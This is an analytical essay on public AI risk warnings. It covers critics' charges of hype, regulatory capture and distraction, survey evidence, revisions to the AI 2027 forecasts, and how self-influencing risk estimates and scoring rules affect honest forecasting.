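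The exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic was more concrete than anything that followed the 2023 pause letter. The two leading rivals were discussing which number to limit, and one had published its own results to help. But OpenAI had only made a proposal and Anthropic had only offered to work on the measurement, so neither step obliged anyone to train a model more slowly.

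## Danger as advertising, and belief in repeated warnings

When Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, they also implied that OpenAI might be able to build it. Critics of the AI industry think that warnings like this help the companies that issue them. They make three claims, any of which could be true without the others:

- Warnings advertise AI, because a technology that could end civilisation must be powerful, and investors and customers want powerful technology.
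- Rules written to prevent a catastrophe favour large companies, which can afford to comply and often help to write them.
- Talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from the harm AI does now.

### Warnings as a sales pitch

In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus repeats his earlier description of outside forecasters' doomsday scenarios as "practically marketing materials" for OpenAI and Anthropic, which can raise more money if investors believe AGI is close.

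Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, accepts that the people who issued the September warnings believe them. He still thinks the warnings create another round of marketing hype as a byproduct, and cites the financial columnist Matt Levine, who often remarks that a technology powerful enough to end the world makes a very good sales pitch. Sincerity is therefore a good reply to the charge of lying, but not to the claim that the warnings sell AI.

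Good evidence suggests that the warnings are sincere. Altman wrote to Musk about the danger in private in 2015, when OpenAI had nothing to sell. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely. Jacob Coxon gave up a very well-paid job at Anthropic, although Karpf expected him to have another job in AI safety within a week.

There is much less evidence that warnings attract money. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, asks whether the September warnings were hype meant to attract investment, but acknowledges that AI stocks fell while the warnings were in the news. The fall is only weak evidence against the advertising claim, since investors may have become more convinced that AI is powerful but sold shares because they expected regulation.

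*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation of why investment and talk of extinction grew together: ChatGPT attracted the investment, and the faster development that followed made people worry. The open letters of 2023 came months after ChatGPT, which fits this explanation. Customers can also judge a product's capability by trying it, without relying on warnings. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, reached annualised revenue of over 2.5 billion dollars nine months after its release, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

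Other dangerous industries have not advertised their dangers. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, notes that the nuclear energy industry always played down the risk of catastrophe. He takes this as showing how unusual the AI companies' strategy is. It could equally mean that danger is poor advertising, and that AI executives who talk about it have some other reason.

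### Rules that suit large companies

In May 2023, Altman told a US Senate committee that the government should license the most capable AI models. A licence can protect established companies because much of the cost of complying is the same for companies of every size. If a licence requires 10 million dollars of tests, the tests cost 0.1% of annual revenue for a company that earns 10 billion dollars and 50% for one that earns 20 million.

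Warnings may also give AI companies more say over the rules, because officials who believe the companies know best will ask them how they should be regulated. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, complains that journalists assume the people who make AI must know best, and that the industry has cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose creations are beyond everyone else's understanding. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, similarly describes technology "prophets" who claim that only they can keep humanity safe.

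The usual reply is that AI companies have fought rules about extreme risk. OpenAI opposed California's 2024 safety bill and, according to Alex Bores, later fought state proposals for outside audits. This opposition is evidence against the claim that companies issue warnings to bring in such rules. But a company could oppose laws and still benefit if the warnings led governments to accept voluntary promises instead. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, which is generally sceptical of the critics, concedes that executives who resist regulation while advocating self-regulation could distract from present harms.

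Karpf thinks the people who warn about AI's dangers want self-regulation. Pachocki and Amodei are counterexamples, since both asked for standards enforced by someone outside the companies. In AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), a June survey by an advocacy group, voters also preferred required review of the most capable models to voluntary review by nearly three to one.

The claim of regulatory capture is plausible for some rules and wrong for others, because a rule's details determine which companies it favours. California's SB 53 applies to large developers, so start-ups avoid the cost of complying. A limit on how fast the most capable models may improve would hurt the leading company most, because its rivals could keep catching up. A licence required of every developer would instead favour the leading company.

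### Attention to present harms

Kayser-Bril, who works for the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch, gives the most detailed version of the distraction claim. In December 1953, American cigarette executives met and decided to answer evidence that smoking was harmful by asking for more research. He argues that AI executives instead direct attention to harm that has not happened yet. He points out that a 2016 US government document and a 2021 European Commission document listed risks from AI without mentioning the collapse of society. In September 2023, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the extinction statement in a speech and then praised the American companies' voluntary rules. He adds that she later pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act.

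This is good evidence that the warnings changed what officials talked about, but not that officials neglected present harms. The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024 with rules against discrimination and other present harms. The Commission formally proposed to delay and loosen parts of the Act in November 2025, more than two years after the speech and at a time when European leaders were worried about competitiveness. Kayser-Bril also suspects that the March 2023 pause letter was a diversion, because executives who signed it did not pause. But the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic never signed it.

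A House of Lords committee called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

Lennard finds the timing of the September 2026 warnings suspicious, because they came as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. Local opposition had already blocked or delayed at least 75 data centre projects, worth about 130 billion dollars, in the first quarter of the year, according to a count cited by Lichtenberg. If the warnings distracted people, this opposition should have weakened afterwards. They may have helped it instead. Even Karpf, who doubts the people giving the warnings, suggests using them as another argument against building data centres.

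*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments, which are the best test of whether warnings about existential risk draw attention away from immediate harms. The 10,800 participants, recruited online between February and June 2024, were all American except for 1,500 Britons in the second study. One group read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were, and how large their impact would be.

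The table shows how the existential-risk headlines changed the ratings, compared with the control group. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the p-values because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and some would appear true by chance.

| What people rated | Study | Change in rating | Adjusted p-value |
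|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | 1 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | 1 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

Only the drop of 0.42 points supports the distraction claim. Its p-value was just above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance, and the drop did not recur in the third and largest study. In the first study, reading about extinction also made people rate AI as more capable of immediate harm. People considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones regardless of what they had read.

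These results make it unlikely that frightening headlines stop ordinary readers from caring about bias or job losses. But while a reader can give both kinds of danger the highest rating, a parliament has limited time and can't spend the same week on superintelligence and deepfakes. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

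### Whether warnings raise support for rules

Short AI timelines may not create the urgency that forecasters often hope for. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) describes a March 2024 experiment on 2,440 American adults by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang. Three groups read that experts expected AI to replace workers in many professions by 2026, 2030 or 2060. A control group got no date. Shorter timelines generally did not increase concern about job loss or support for retraining, limits on automation or a universal basic income. Taken together, the three messages made people somewhat more worried about unemployment but did not change which policies they supported.

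Of the three dates, only the most distant, 2060, significantly increased worry about losing jobs by itself. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that Menon and Zhang suggest this date may have seemed more credible. One significant result out of three could be chance. If the effect is real, a forecaster who names an early date to sound urgent may fail to convince readers who would have believed a later one.

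Extinction may be an even harder message to campaign on. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that the public is more concerned about nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to relationships and mental health. They think people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't connect human extinction with their own lives. If they are right, the distraction claim is also less plausible, because a message that doesn't hold people's attention can't distract them much from anything else.

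Experiments on members of the public are a poor guide to how national leaders and AI executives respond to warnings. Participants read a short text once and answer immediately, whereas a minister hears the same warning for years from advisers, lobbyists and other governments. Rare reactions are also hard to detect in an average. If a warning leads one reader in a thousand to draft a law or found a company, a survey of 3,000 people will include only about three of them. Neither Hoes and Gilardi nor Menon and Zhang tested different probabilities of extinction, so their results can't show whether an estimate of 20% would have more effect than one of 5%.

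### AI 2027's changing dates

A forecast with a date in its title is easy to remember and to call wrong. *AI 2027*, whose lead author was Daniel Kokotajlo, appeared in April 2025. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the dates by which Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving. The last row of the table applies the roughly 18-month shift that the group announced in April 2026.

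| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Neither man's median was 2027 when the scenario came out. The subtitle of Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* was "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". The year in the title was closer to a mode, the single most likely year. A forecaster might give AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in each of the next two years, and spread the other 50% thinly over later years. The mode would be 2027, but the median would be the end of 2029, when there is an even chance that AGI has arrived.

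In January 2026 the AI Futures Project complained that several newspapers had compared the mode of its old forecast with the median of its new one. That mistake makes a forecast appear to move later even if it hasn't changed. In this case the forecasts had moved, but by less than the articles implied. The title *AI 2027* contributed to the confusion. Lifland admits in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the title led people to focus on the date more than the group had expected, and that some were annoyed to learn that 2027 wasn't the median.

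Sriram Krishnan, then a senior White House adviser on AI, was among those annoyed. According to Marcus, Krishnan was angry at having been misled when Kokotajlo gave his later date in November 2025. Marcus concluded that the United States had built its national policy on a fantasy and that AGI would not arrive during Trump's second term.

Krishnan may never have believed the scenario's warning, so his anger doesn't prove that the revision changed his mind. He had come to the White House from Andreessen Horowitz, the investment firm whose founders had objected to Biden's approach to AI. But even though 2027 had not yet begun, the revision gave an official who already disliked the forecast a simple reason to ignore the next one.

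Events soon weakened that reason. By April 2026, AI agents had improved at programming faster than the AI Futures Project expected. The group had thought that the length of programming task an AI could complete was doubling every five and a half months, and now put the figure at four to four and a half. Kokotajlo moved his date for fully automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) reports that on 10 November the group predicted that an AI able to match the researchers at an AI company would arrive in 2027. That is a different milestone from AGI, so it doesn't vindicate the original title, but Marcus's certainty about Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029, now looks much less justified.

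Krishnan had left by then. He announced in June that he would go at the end of the month and gave no reason, according to Reuters' *White House AI policy adviser Krishnan to leave position* (2026). By then the administration had started restricting models, though because of what they could already do rather than because of a forecast.

Many others remained unconvinced. Wennerberg asked at a book talk why critics of data centres and people worried about extinction had so little to do with each other, and the audience laughed. He partly blames the way the warnings are delivered. Hubinger gave his figure for human extinction as if it were a fun fact, and the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris gave a "maybe 20%" chance that AI would end normal life within a year, in the middle of a long and heavily qualified post. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, writes as a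 sceptic but thinks it wrong to dismiss people who give such warnings as charlatans, partly because some have impressive forecasting records.

Kokotajlo is one of them. In 2021 he published predictions for the years up to 2026, which Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026) judges "frighteningly accurate". Two of his errors were expecting events too late. He predicted that the United States would restrict chip exports to China in 2024 and that AI would beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in 2022. This record is better evidence of how far to trust him than a change of about two years in a median forecast.

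### How audiences discount warnings

A missed date should reduce trust in a forecaster more when the forecast was more confident. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a forecaster is reliable, and that if the forecaster isn't, AGI has a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. If the forecaster put the chance at 80% and AGI does not arrive by then, the reader's trust should fall from 50% to 18%. If the forecaster put it at 20%, roughly what Lifland thought Kokotajlo still believed after his revisions, trust should fall only to 47%. But a reader who saw only the title may react as though the forecaster had been certain.

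Repetition can also make a warning more believable. Lichtenberg cites Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's idea of an availability cascade, in which a claim, true or false, seems more plausible each time people hear it, whatever the evidence. Coxon's warning reached by far the largest audience, even though Hinton and several others had already given much the same one. So repeated warnings don't always lose their effect, but a large reaction to a warning is poor evidence that it is right.

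Discounting of warnings becomes harder to correct when an audience expects exaggeration. Suppose a government will act if it believes the risk is at least 20%, and a forecaster privately estimates 30%. If officials assume that forecasters double their figures, they will read an honest 30% as 15% and do nothing. The forecaster has to publish 60% to convey the true estimate. Officials who later learn the private figure will conclude that they were right to halve the published one. Their expectation is then self-fulfilling, and forecasters who stay honest have their estimates halved anyway.

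Forecasters who double their figures could start tripling them to be safe. Officials would then learn to divide by three, and would treat an honest estimate of 30% as 10%. Because probabilities can't exceed 100%, forecasters who triple would also have to publish the same figure for every private estimate above a third. Officials could then no longer distinguish a private estimate of 35% from one of 90%, even if they knew exactly how much everyone exaggerates.

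Some audiences give forecasters the opposite incentive. If people find early dates implausible, as Menon and Zhang suspect, a forecaster who wants to be believed may choose a later date or bury the number in qualifications, as Shlegeris did.

A suspected ulterior motive is a reason to ignore a warning, but not to believe the opposite. Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, think the executives calling for a slowdown may be serving themselves, but argue that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic. If an executive would issue the same warning whether or not AI was dangerous, the warning is not evidence either way, and a reader who thought the risk was 10% beforehand should still think so. A warning that requires a personal sacrifice, such as a resignation, deserves more weight because fewer people would give it without believing it.

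Forecasters also discount each other's views, sometimes too heavily. In 2021 Lifland's median estimate for when AGI would arrive was 2060, partly because he assumed people who worked on AI safety were biased towards short timelines. By April 2025 he had moved it to 2031.

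## Risk models that include their own influence

Readers of a risk estimate may regulate AI, race to build it or stop paying attention, but the models behind such estimates seldom include these reactions. Sarma and colleagues call the interaction between forecasts and strategy an "often-overlooked feature of forecasting". They say shared timelines could help people coordinate safety research and prepare regulation. They also warn that forecasters and AI companies may make the same mistakes because they share social networks and incentives. They advise decision-makers to allow for these effects but do not explain how, and none of the five priority areas in their research agenda concerns how people respond to forecasts.

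### The missing arrow

A causal risk model is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, each running from a cause to its effect. A simple model of AI risk has three variables: whether developers adopt strong safeguards, whether they enter a crash race, and whether a catastrophe happens. Arrows run from the first two to the third. The modeller estimates the probability of safeguards, the probability of a race, and the chance of catastrophe under each combination of the two, then calculates the overall risk.

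No arrow in the model points to safeguards or to racing, so their probabilities are fixed. But developers and governments can read the published estimate and may change their choices in response, and the model has no arrow from the estimate to those choices.

With this arrow added, causes still come before their effects. The modeller publishes an estimate, people react, and then a catastrophe either happens or doesn't. But the calculation is circular, because the modeller has to predict how people will react to an estimate that itself depends on their reaction.

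Ortmann (2025), in *Performative Paternalism*, writes the circle as an equation for an epidemic:

I(t) = F(t) + P(I(t + 1)) + e.

Here I(t) is the number of infections at time t, F(t) covers the disease and its surroundings, and e is an error term. P is the effect of people's reactions to the forecast for the next period. A model without P gives biased forecasts once people start to react. For long-range forecasts, Ortmann suggests solving for an equilibrium. For a risk estimate, this means finding a consistent estimate, one that is still correct after people have reacted to it.

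### A worked example

Suppose that the chance of an AI catastrophe depends on safeguards and racing as follows. The figures are invented.

| | No crash race | Crash race |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong safeguards** | 5% | 15% |
| **No strong safeguards** | 20% | 40% |

If nobody publishes an estimate, strong safeguards have a probability of 0.2 and a crash race has a probability of 0.3, independently of each other. The overall risk is then

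0.14 × 5% + 0.06 × 15% + 0.56 × 20% + 0.24 × 40% = 22.4%.

Now add the missing arrow. Suppose that publishing a risk of p raises the probability of safeguards to 0.2 + 1.5p, because it alarms regulators, and the probability of a race to 0.3 + p, because it convinces governments that AI is powerful. A modeller who publishes 22.4% raises both probabilities to a little over 0.5, and the true risk falls to 19.6%. The response function is

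f(p) = 0.224 − 0.09p − 0.15p²,

and the consistent estimate is 20%, at which safeguards and a race each have a probability of 0.5.

The risk has fallen by only 2.4 points because two opposing reactions nearly cancel. Safeguards went from unlikely to an even chance, which by itself would have cut the risk to 17%. The greater chance of a race would by itself have raised it to 26%.

A slightly different reaction would make publication harmful. If publication raised the probability of safeguards to 0.5 but the probability of a race to 0.7, the risk would be 23%, which is higher than without publication. With safeguards at 0.5, the risk is the same with or without publication when the probability of a race is 0.66. Starting from the probabilities without publication, raising the probability of safeguards by one percentage point lowers the risk by 0.18 percentage points, and raising the probability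 of a race by one point increases the risk by the same amount. Whether publication helps therefore depends mainly on which of the two probabilities it raises more.

It also matters whether the governments that adopt safeguards are the same ones that race. Suppose that safeguards and racing each still have a probability of 0.5 after publication. If frightened governments always do both or neither, the risk is 17.5%. If they always do exactly one, the risk is 22.5%, and publication has not reduced it. A modeller who estimated both probabilities perfectly could still misjudge the effect of publishing by assuming that the two responses were independent.

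### What happened to epidemic models

Epidemiologists faced this problem in 2020. On 16 March, Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London published Report 9, predicting that Covid-19 would overwhelm Britain's National Health Service within weeks unless the government took drastic action. White, in *How models change the world*, calls the report pivotal because the government abruptly changed course in the following days.

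Van Basshuysen, White and colleagues (2021) argue in *Three Ways in Which Pandemic Models May Perform a Pandemic* that the Imperial report may have influenced the epidemic through scientific advisers, ministers and the public. The government's scientific advisory group had been offering ministers a choice of measures. Two days after it first discussed the report, it made a single recommendation, to close schools immediately. A graph in the report compared expected demand for critical care beds with the number available, and may have first shown some advisers how big the gap was. Ministers adopted almost all of the Imperial team's recommended measures within days. The report's direct effect on the public is more speculative, because many people reduced their contacts before any rule required it but could have been reacting to news of infections.

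The public's reaction matters because the Imperial model was particularly sensitive to how much social distancing reduces contact between people, which depends on more than the rules. For much of the pandemic, Germany let a household meet only one other person at a time. Someone could obey by seeing a different friend every night or by seeing the same friend all winter, and a frightened person is more likely to keep to one friend. By frightening people, the team's forecasts could therefore change one of their own most important inputs.

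Some epidemic models let behaviour change as the disease spreads. Suppose each infected person infects three others, so that 100 cases become 8,100 after four rounds. If people instead cut their contacts as cases rise, so that each infected person infects 3 ÷ (1 + cases/1,000) others, the 100 cases become only about 1,600 after four rounds and eventually level off at 2,000. Similarly, Ortmann notes that many Covid-19 models predicted exponential growth where cases often grew only linearly.

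But the people in this improved model react to infections, not to the forecast, so it still omits the effect of publication on behaviour. Van Basshuysen and colleagues acknowledge that the two reactions are hard to separate, because people often get case numbers and forecasts from the same news reports. Models of AI risk also need to include reactions to both events and forecasts, and the reactions to events may matter more. The US government restricted AI models in 2026 because of what Claude Mythos could do, after dismissing most warnings.

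Even a government's reaction to events can change quickly. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues observed that AI had passed professional examinations and mastered tests designed to stay hard for years, but that no single milestone had changed policy dramatically. Anthropic's disclosure about Mythos came within months. A modeller who had estimated the government's reaction from its record up to then would have underestimated it.

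Forecasts can also affect how people receive later ones. When deaths in Britain stayed far below the Imperial team's figures for a weaker response, critics called the model too pessimistic. But the team had never predicted those figures for the policy that ministers adopted. Van Basshuysen and colleagues think this controversy may have contributed to the government's refusal in autumn 2020 to impose a short "circuit-breaker" lockdown, which its advisers urged increasingly strongly.

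### Four ways to handle influence

The simplest way to handle influence is to ignore it and say so. The modeller in the worked example would publish 22.4% and add that the figure assumes nobody reacts to it. The modeller doesn't need to know the response function, and the error in this example is less than three points. This approach works badly when the response is large, or when journalists quote the number without the assumption. The assumption can also protect a bad model from criticism because, as Ortmann points out, it is difficult to check what would have happened if nobody had reacted.

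A modeller can instead publish conditional forecasts, such as the four percentages in the example's table. The philosopher Eric Winsberg calls such forecasts projections, to distinguish them from predictions of what will happen. Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to use conditional questions, such as how AI timelines would change under different investment or diplomatic policies, so that officials can see what their choices would affect. They expect that senior officials will need to direct this, because agencies rarely connect forecasts to plans on their own.

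Conditional forecasts need conditions precise enough to check, and they work best when one reader controls the condition. A doctor can tell a patient what will happen if he keeps smoking, and the patient can decide whether to quit. Ortmann contrasts this with an economist who announces that a bank will fail if 10% of its customers withdraw their money. No single customer controls that condition, and the announcement may make a true forecast false by making everyone so nervous that withdrawals by 5% are enough.

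The third way is to model the response and publish the consistent estimate, 20%. This gives readers a single figure that accounts for their reactions, but it needs a response function. Ortmann raises four objections: the data may not exist, a simpler model may be more useful, the new model will influence people too, and deciding to correct for influence is itself a value judgement. The objection about further influence seems the weakest, since a consistent estimate already allows for people's reactions to it. That objection applies only if people also react to how the modeller reached the figure. For example, officials who learn that the modeller expects strong safeguards might leave the work to somebody else.

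The lack of data is far more serious, because a wrong correction can be worse than none. Suppose the modeller publishes 20%, but the probability of a race responds to the estimate twice as strongly as the modeller believed. That probability then reaches 0.7 and the true risk is 23%, so the estimate is three points too low. If the modeller had ignored influence and published 22.4%, the estimate would have been only half a point too low.

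The last way is to publish several scenarios without probabilities. Sarma and colleagues compare this to military planners preparing for a war over Taiwan because it is plausible and would matter a lot, without first agreeing on how likely it is. Governments could likewise look for measures that would help in many AI scenarios, such as hiring technical experts and testing models. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) also recommend showing several scenarios side by side, with conditional wording, in *Save 2050*, a proposal for a worldwide forecasting platform. They worry that a single gloomy forecast that everyone trusted would cause panic or resignation.

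Readers of such scenarios will supply their own probabilities. In the worked example, a reader who treats all four outcomes as equally likely will put the risk at 20%, while one who remembers only the worst will put it at 40%. Leaving out probabilities also makes it hard to decide how much to spend. Sarma and colleagues themselves warn that people can defend almost any precaution by pointing to a catastrophe that might happen. Scenarios can also influence readers without giving a number, and the one that most readers remember could affect their decisions more than a percentage would.

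### Whether modellers should correct for their influence

Someone who knows the response function could use it to find the most accurate estimate or the most useful one. In the worked example, the accurate estimate is 20%. Publishing 40% would raise the probability of safeguards to 0.8 and the probability of a race to 0.7, which would lower the true risk to 16.4%. A modeller who cared more about safety than accuracy would have a reason to publish 40%.

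van Basshuysen and colleagues reject this as "wishful modelling". They think people may praise a model afterwards for having changed the course of an epidemic, just as they may praise a doctor whose warning made a patient live more healthily. But they do not think modellers should build, choose or use a model for the sake of its effects. They have much less objection to building a model that includes its own influence, because the aim is still to describe the world correctly.

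Winsberg and his colleague Stephanie Harvard take a stricter view. Ortmann reports that they think influencing people is never a legitimate purpose for a model. A scientist who publishes an unlikely worst case to make people act has already decided for them that the benefits of acting outweigh the drawbacks. Reasonable people disagreed about this during the pandemic, as they do now about AI.

Donal Khosrowi, one of van Basshuysen's co-authors, later proposed a principle he calls orthogonality, under which modellers' choices should not depend on which outcomes they consider desirable. The 20% estimate passes this test, because a modeller who wants AI to advance quickly and one who wants it to stop would both calculate it, but the 40% estimate fails. Khosrowi also accepts that correcting for influence has consequences. In the example, publishing the uncorrected 22.4% would leave the world very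 slightly safer than publishing the correct 20%, because it would alarm people a little more.

When a model has more than one consistent estimate, the principle doesn't determine which one to publish. Ortmann discusses the common description of climate change as a "tragedy of the commons", in which each country gains by continuing to emit, no matter what the others do. Governments that believe this may keep emitting, which will make the description look correct. Ortmann and Walter Veit have argued that if a more cooperative description would be equally self-fulfilling, scientists should prefer it. Similarly, in the model of two governments that race only if they expect each other to race, racing and restraint are both consistent. Accuracy can't settle which one a modeller should predict, so it would be better to publish both.

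Such openness removes much of the objection to influence. Ortmann notes that economists who design auctions openly use their models to change how people bid, without deceiving anyone. Philosophers are still arguing about cases where the influence is less visible. *Performativity Untangled* (2026) describes recent controversies over what scientists owe the public when their work contributes to self-fulfilling prophecies.

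### Measuring the response to AI risk estimates

The main objection to including influence in a model of AI risk is that nobody can measure the response function. Researchers have only one history to study, and in it the warnings came alongside new products, accidents and elections. Only a few governments and companies matter, and their reactions change over time. No evidence supports the slopes of 1.5 and 1 in the worked example.

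A modeller can still calculate how much this ignorance matters. The table gives the consistent estimate in the worked example when each probability changes by half a point (a weak response) or one and a half points (a strong response) for each point of published risk.

| | Race responds weakly | Race responds strongly |
|---|---|---|
| **Safeguards respond weakly** | 22.3% | 26.7% |
| **Safeguards respond strongly** | 18.8% | 21.4% |

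The estimates range from 18.8% to 26.7%, a much narrower range than the one caused by uncertainty about AI itself. If all four risks in the original table were half as large, the unpublished estimate would be 11.2%, and if they were twice as large, it would be 44.8%. A crude response function is therefore good enough for estimating how dangerous AI is, but not for judging whether publication makes the world safer, because the estimates fall on both sides of 22.4%, the risk without publication.

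Van Basshuysen, in *Performative Power in Science*, suggests that statisticians might use synthetic controls to estimate what would have happened without a forecast. This method compares the place that received the forecast with a weighted average of places that did not, with weights chosen so that the past records match. It would suit a report that only one state legislature read, but not Hubinger's estimate, which reached every government at about the same time and left none to compare against.

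The steps between publication and action, including what van Basshuysen calls reach and acceptance, would be easier to study. Researchers could estimate reach by counting citations in hearings and official documents. They could study acceptance by randomly assigning officials different risk figures, such as 5%, 20% or 50%, and asking which policies they would support. Organisers of exercises like the one the AI Futures Project runs could test the effect on racing by varying the estimate that players read beforehand. Players have nothing at stake and may behave differently from real governments, but the results would at least show whether a higher figure makes players more inclined to race or to negotiate.

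Modellers can't infer an estimate's influence from its quality. In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that economies shrink when public debt exceeds 90% of national income, and governments used the finding to justify spending cuts. Three years later a graduate student and his co-authors found a spreadsheet error and other flaws. Van Basshuysen thinks that similar results from other economists had probably added to the finding's influence in the meantime.

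That case also suggests that people respond to a body of similar estimates more than to any one of them. If officials average ten published estimates that they trust equally, a ten-point change in one moves the average by one point, and any reaction is a tenth as strong as it would be if they read only that estimate. Ignoring influence therefore probably causes little error in most individual estimates. The error would be larger for an official government assessment, or for a figure that many forecasters copy from one another.

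Governments could also reveal part of the response function. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments decide in advance which developments would make them reconsider their plans, such as AI systems automating more than half of AI research. They warn against making the response automatic, because officials can't foresee the circumstances. Even so, if a government announced what would make it act, modellers would have better evidence than its past behaviour provides. If it instead announced a level of estimated risk, rather than an observable event, forecasters would know what estimate to publish to make it act.

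## Whether to publish an estimate, and in what form

A forecaster who knows which number would make a government act has a reason to publish that number, whether or not it is accurate. The usual safeguard is to grade forecasts with a proper scoring rule, a formula (commonly squared error) under which forecasters expect the best score by reporting what they believe. This safeguard fails when the forecast can change the outcome.

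### Why accuracy scores stop rewarding honesty

In the earlier case where alarm makes developers hurry, so that f(p) = 0.05 + 0.8p, a false forecast of 0% has a much smaller expected squared error (0.05) than the consistent forecast of 25% (0.1875).

Even a very small lie improves the forecaster's expected score. Publishing 24% lowers the true risk to 24.2%. The 0.2-point gap adds 0.000004 to the expected error, but the lower risk also makes the outcome easier to predict, which removes about 0.004, a thousand times as much. The error added by a small lie grows with the square of its size, while the gain from changing the risk grows in proportion to its size. Honestly publishing a consistent estimate between 0 and 100% can therefore give the best score only if a small change in the forecast would not affect the risk, or if the estimate is exactly 50%.

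Changing the scoring rule does not, in general, ensure that an honest forecast scores best when the forecast affects the outcome. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that for any strictly proper rule, the outcome can respond to the forecast in such a way that only one estimate would remain accurate once published, and that estimate does not score best. If the response function is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the probability that an honest forecast scores best is zero, leaving aside forecasts of complete certainty.

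The more strongly people respond to a forecast, the further the forecaster may have to misstate the risk to get the best score. Under squared error, the best-scoring forecast can differ from the true probability by up to half the slope of the response function, so a slope of 0.2 allows an error of ten percentage points. At that slope, if the consistent estimate is 12.5%, the forecaster scores best by publishing 0%, which leaves a true risk of 10%.

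Oesterheld and colleagues found a remedy for yes-or-no forecasts. If someone can set an upper limit on how strongly the outcome responds to the forecast, some scoring rules make the best-scoring forecast as close to honest as one likes. But the reward for accuracy under these rules varies enormously with the probability. An expert might stand to gain millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents near one-half. No proper scoring rule can achieve the same closeness when there are three or more outcomes, as in a forecast that distinguishes extinction, a lesser disaster and no disaster.

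Prediction markets do better in theory. If each trader is too small to move the price much, nobody gains by steering, and the price settles close to a consistent estimate.

### Competing forecasters

Conditional forecasts solve part of the problem that publishing an estimate can change the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) proves that a correct conditional forecast always exists if publication affects the outcome only by changing the response that the forecast is conditioned on. But the forecaster can still gain by lying about an option so that the government rejects it.

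Suppose a treaty has a 50% chance of preventing a catastrophe, a national programme has a 25% chance, and the government picks whichever option the forecaster rates higher. A forecaster who reports both chances honestly expects a squared error of 0.25. If he gives the treaty only a 20% chance, the government picks the national programme, which he has forecast correctly, and his expected error falls to about 0.19. Nobody can find out that he lied about the treaty, because it is never tried. Boeken and colleagues take these numbers from an example by Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm, who proved in 2010 that when there is only one forecaster, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can reliably prevent this kind of misreporting.

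Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, avoids the result by using two or more forecasters. Each one's score is their own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others, so the scores always add up to zero. Steering the government towards a predictable option makes everyone more accurate by the same amount, so nobody gains from it. Suppose one forecaster gives the treaty 20%, another honestly gives it 50%, and the government picks the treaty after using the more hopeful figure for each option. The liar then expects an error of 0.34 and the honest forecaster 0.25, so the lie lowers the liar's score by 0.09 and raises the rival's by the same amount.

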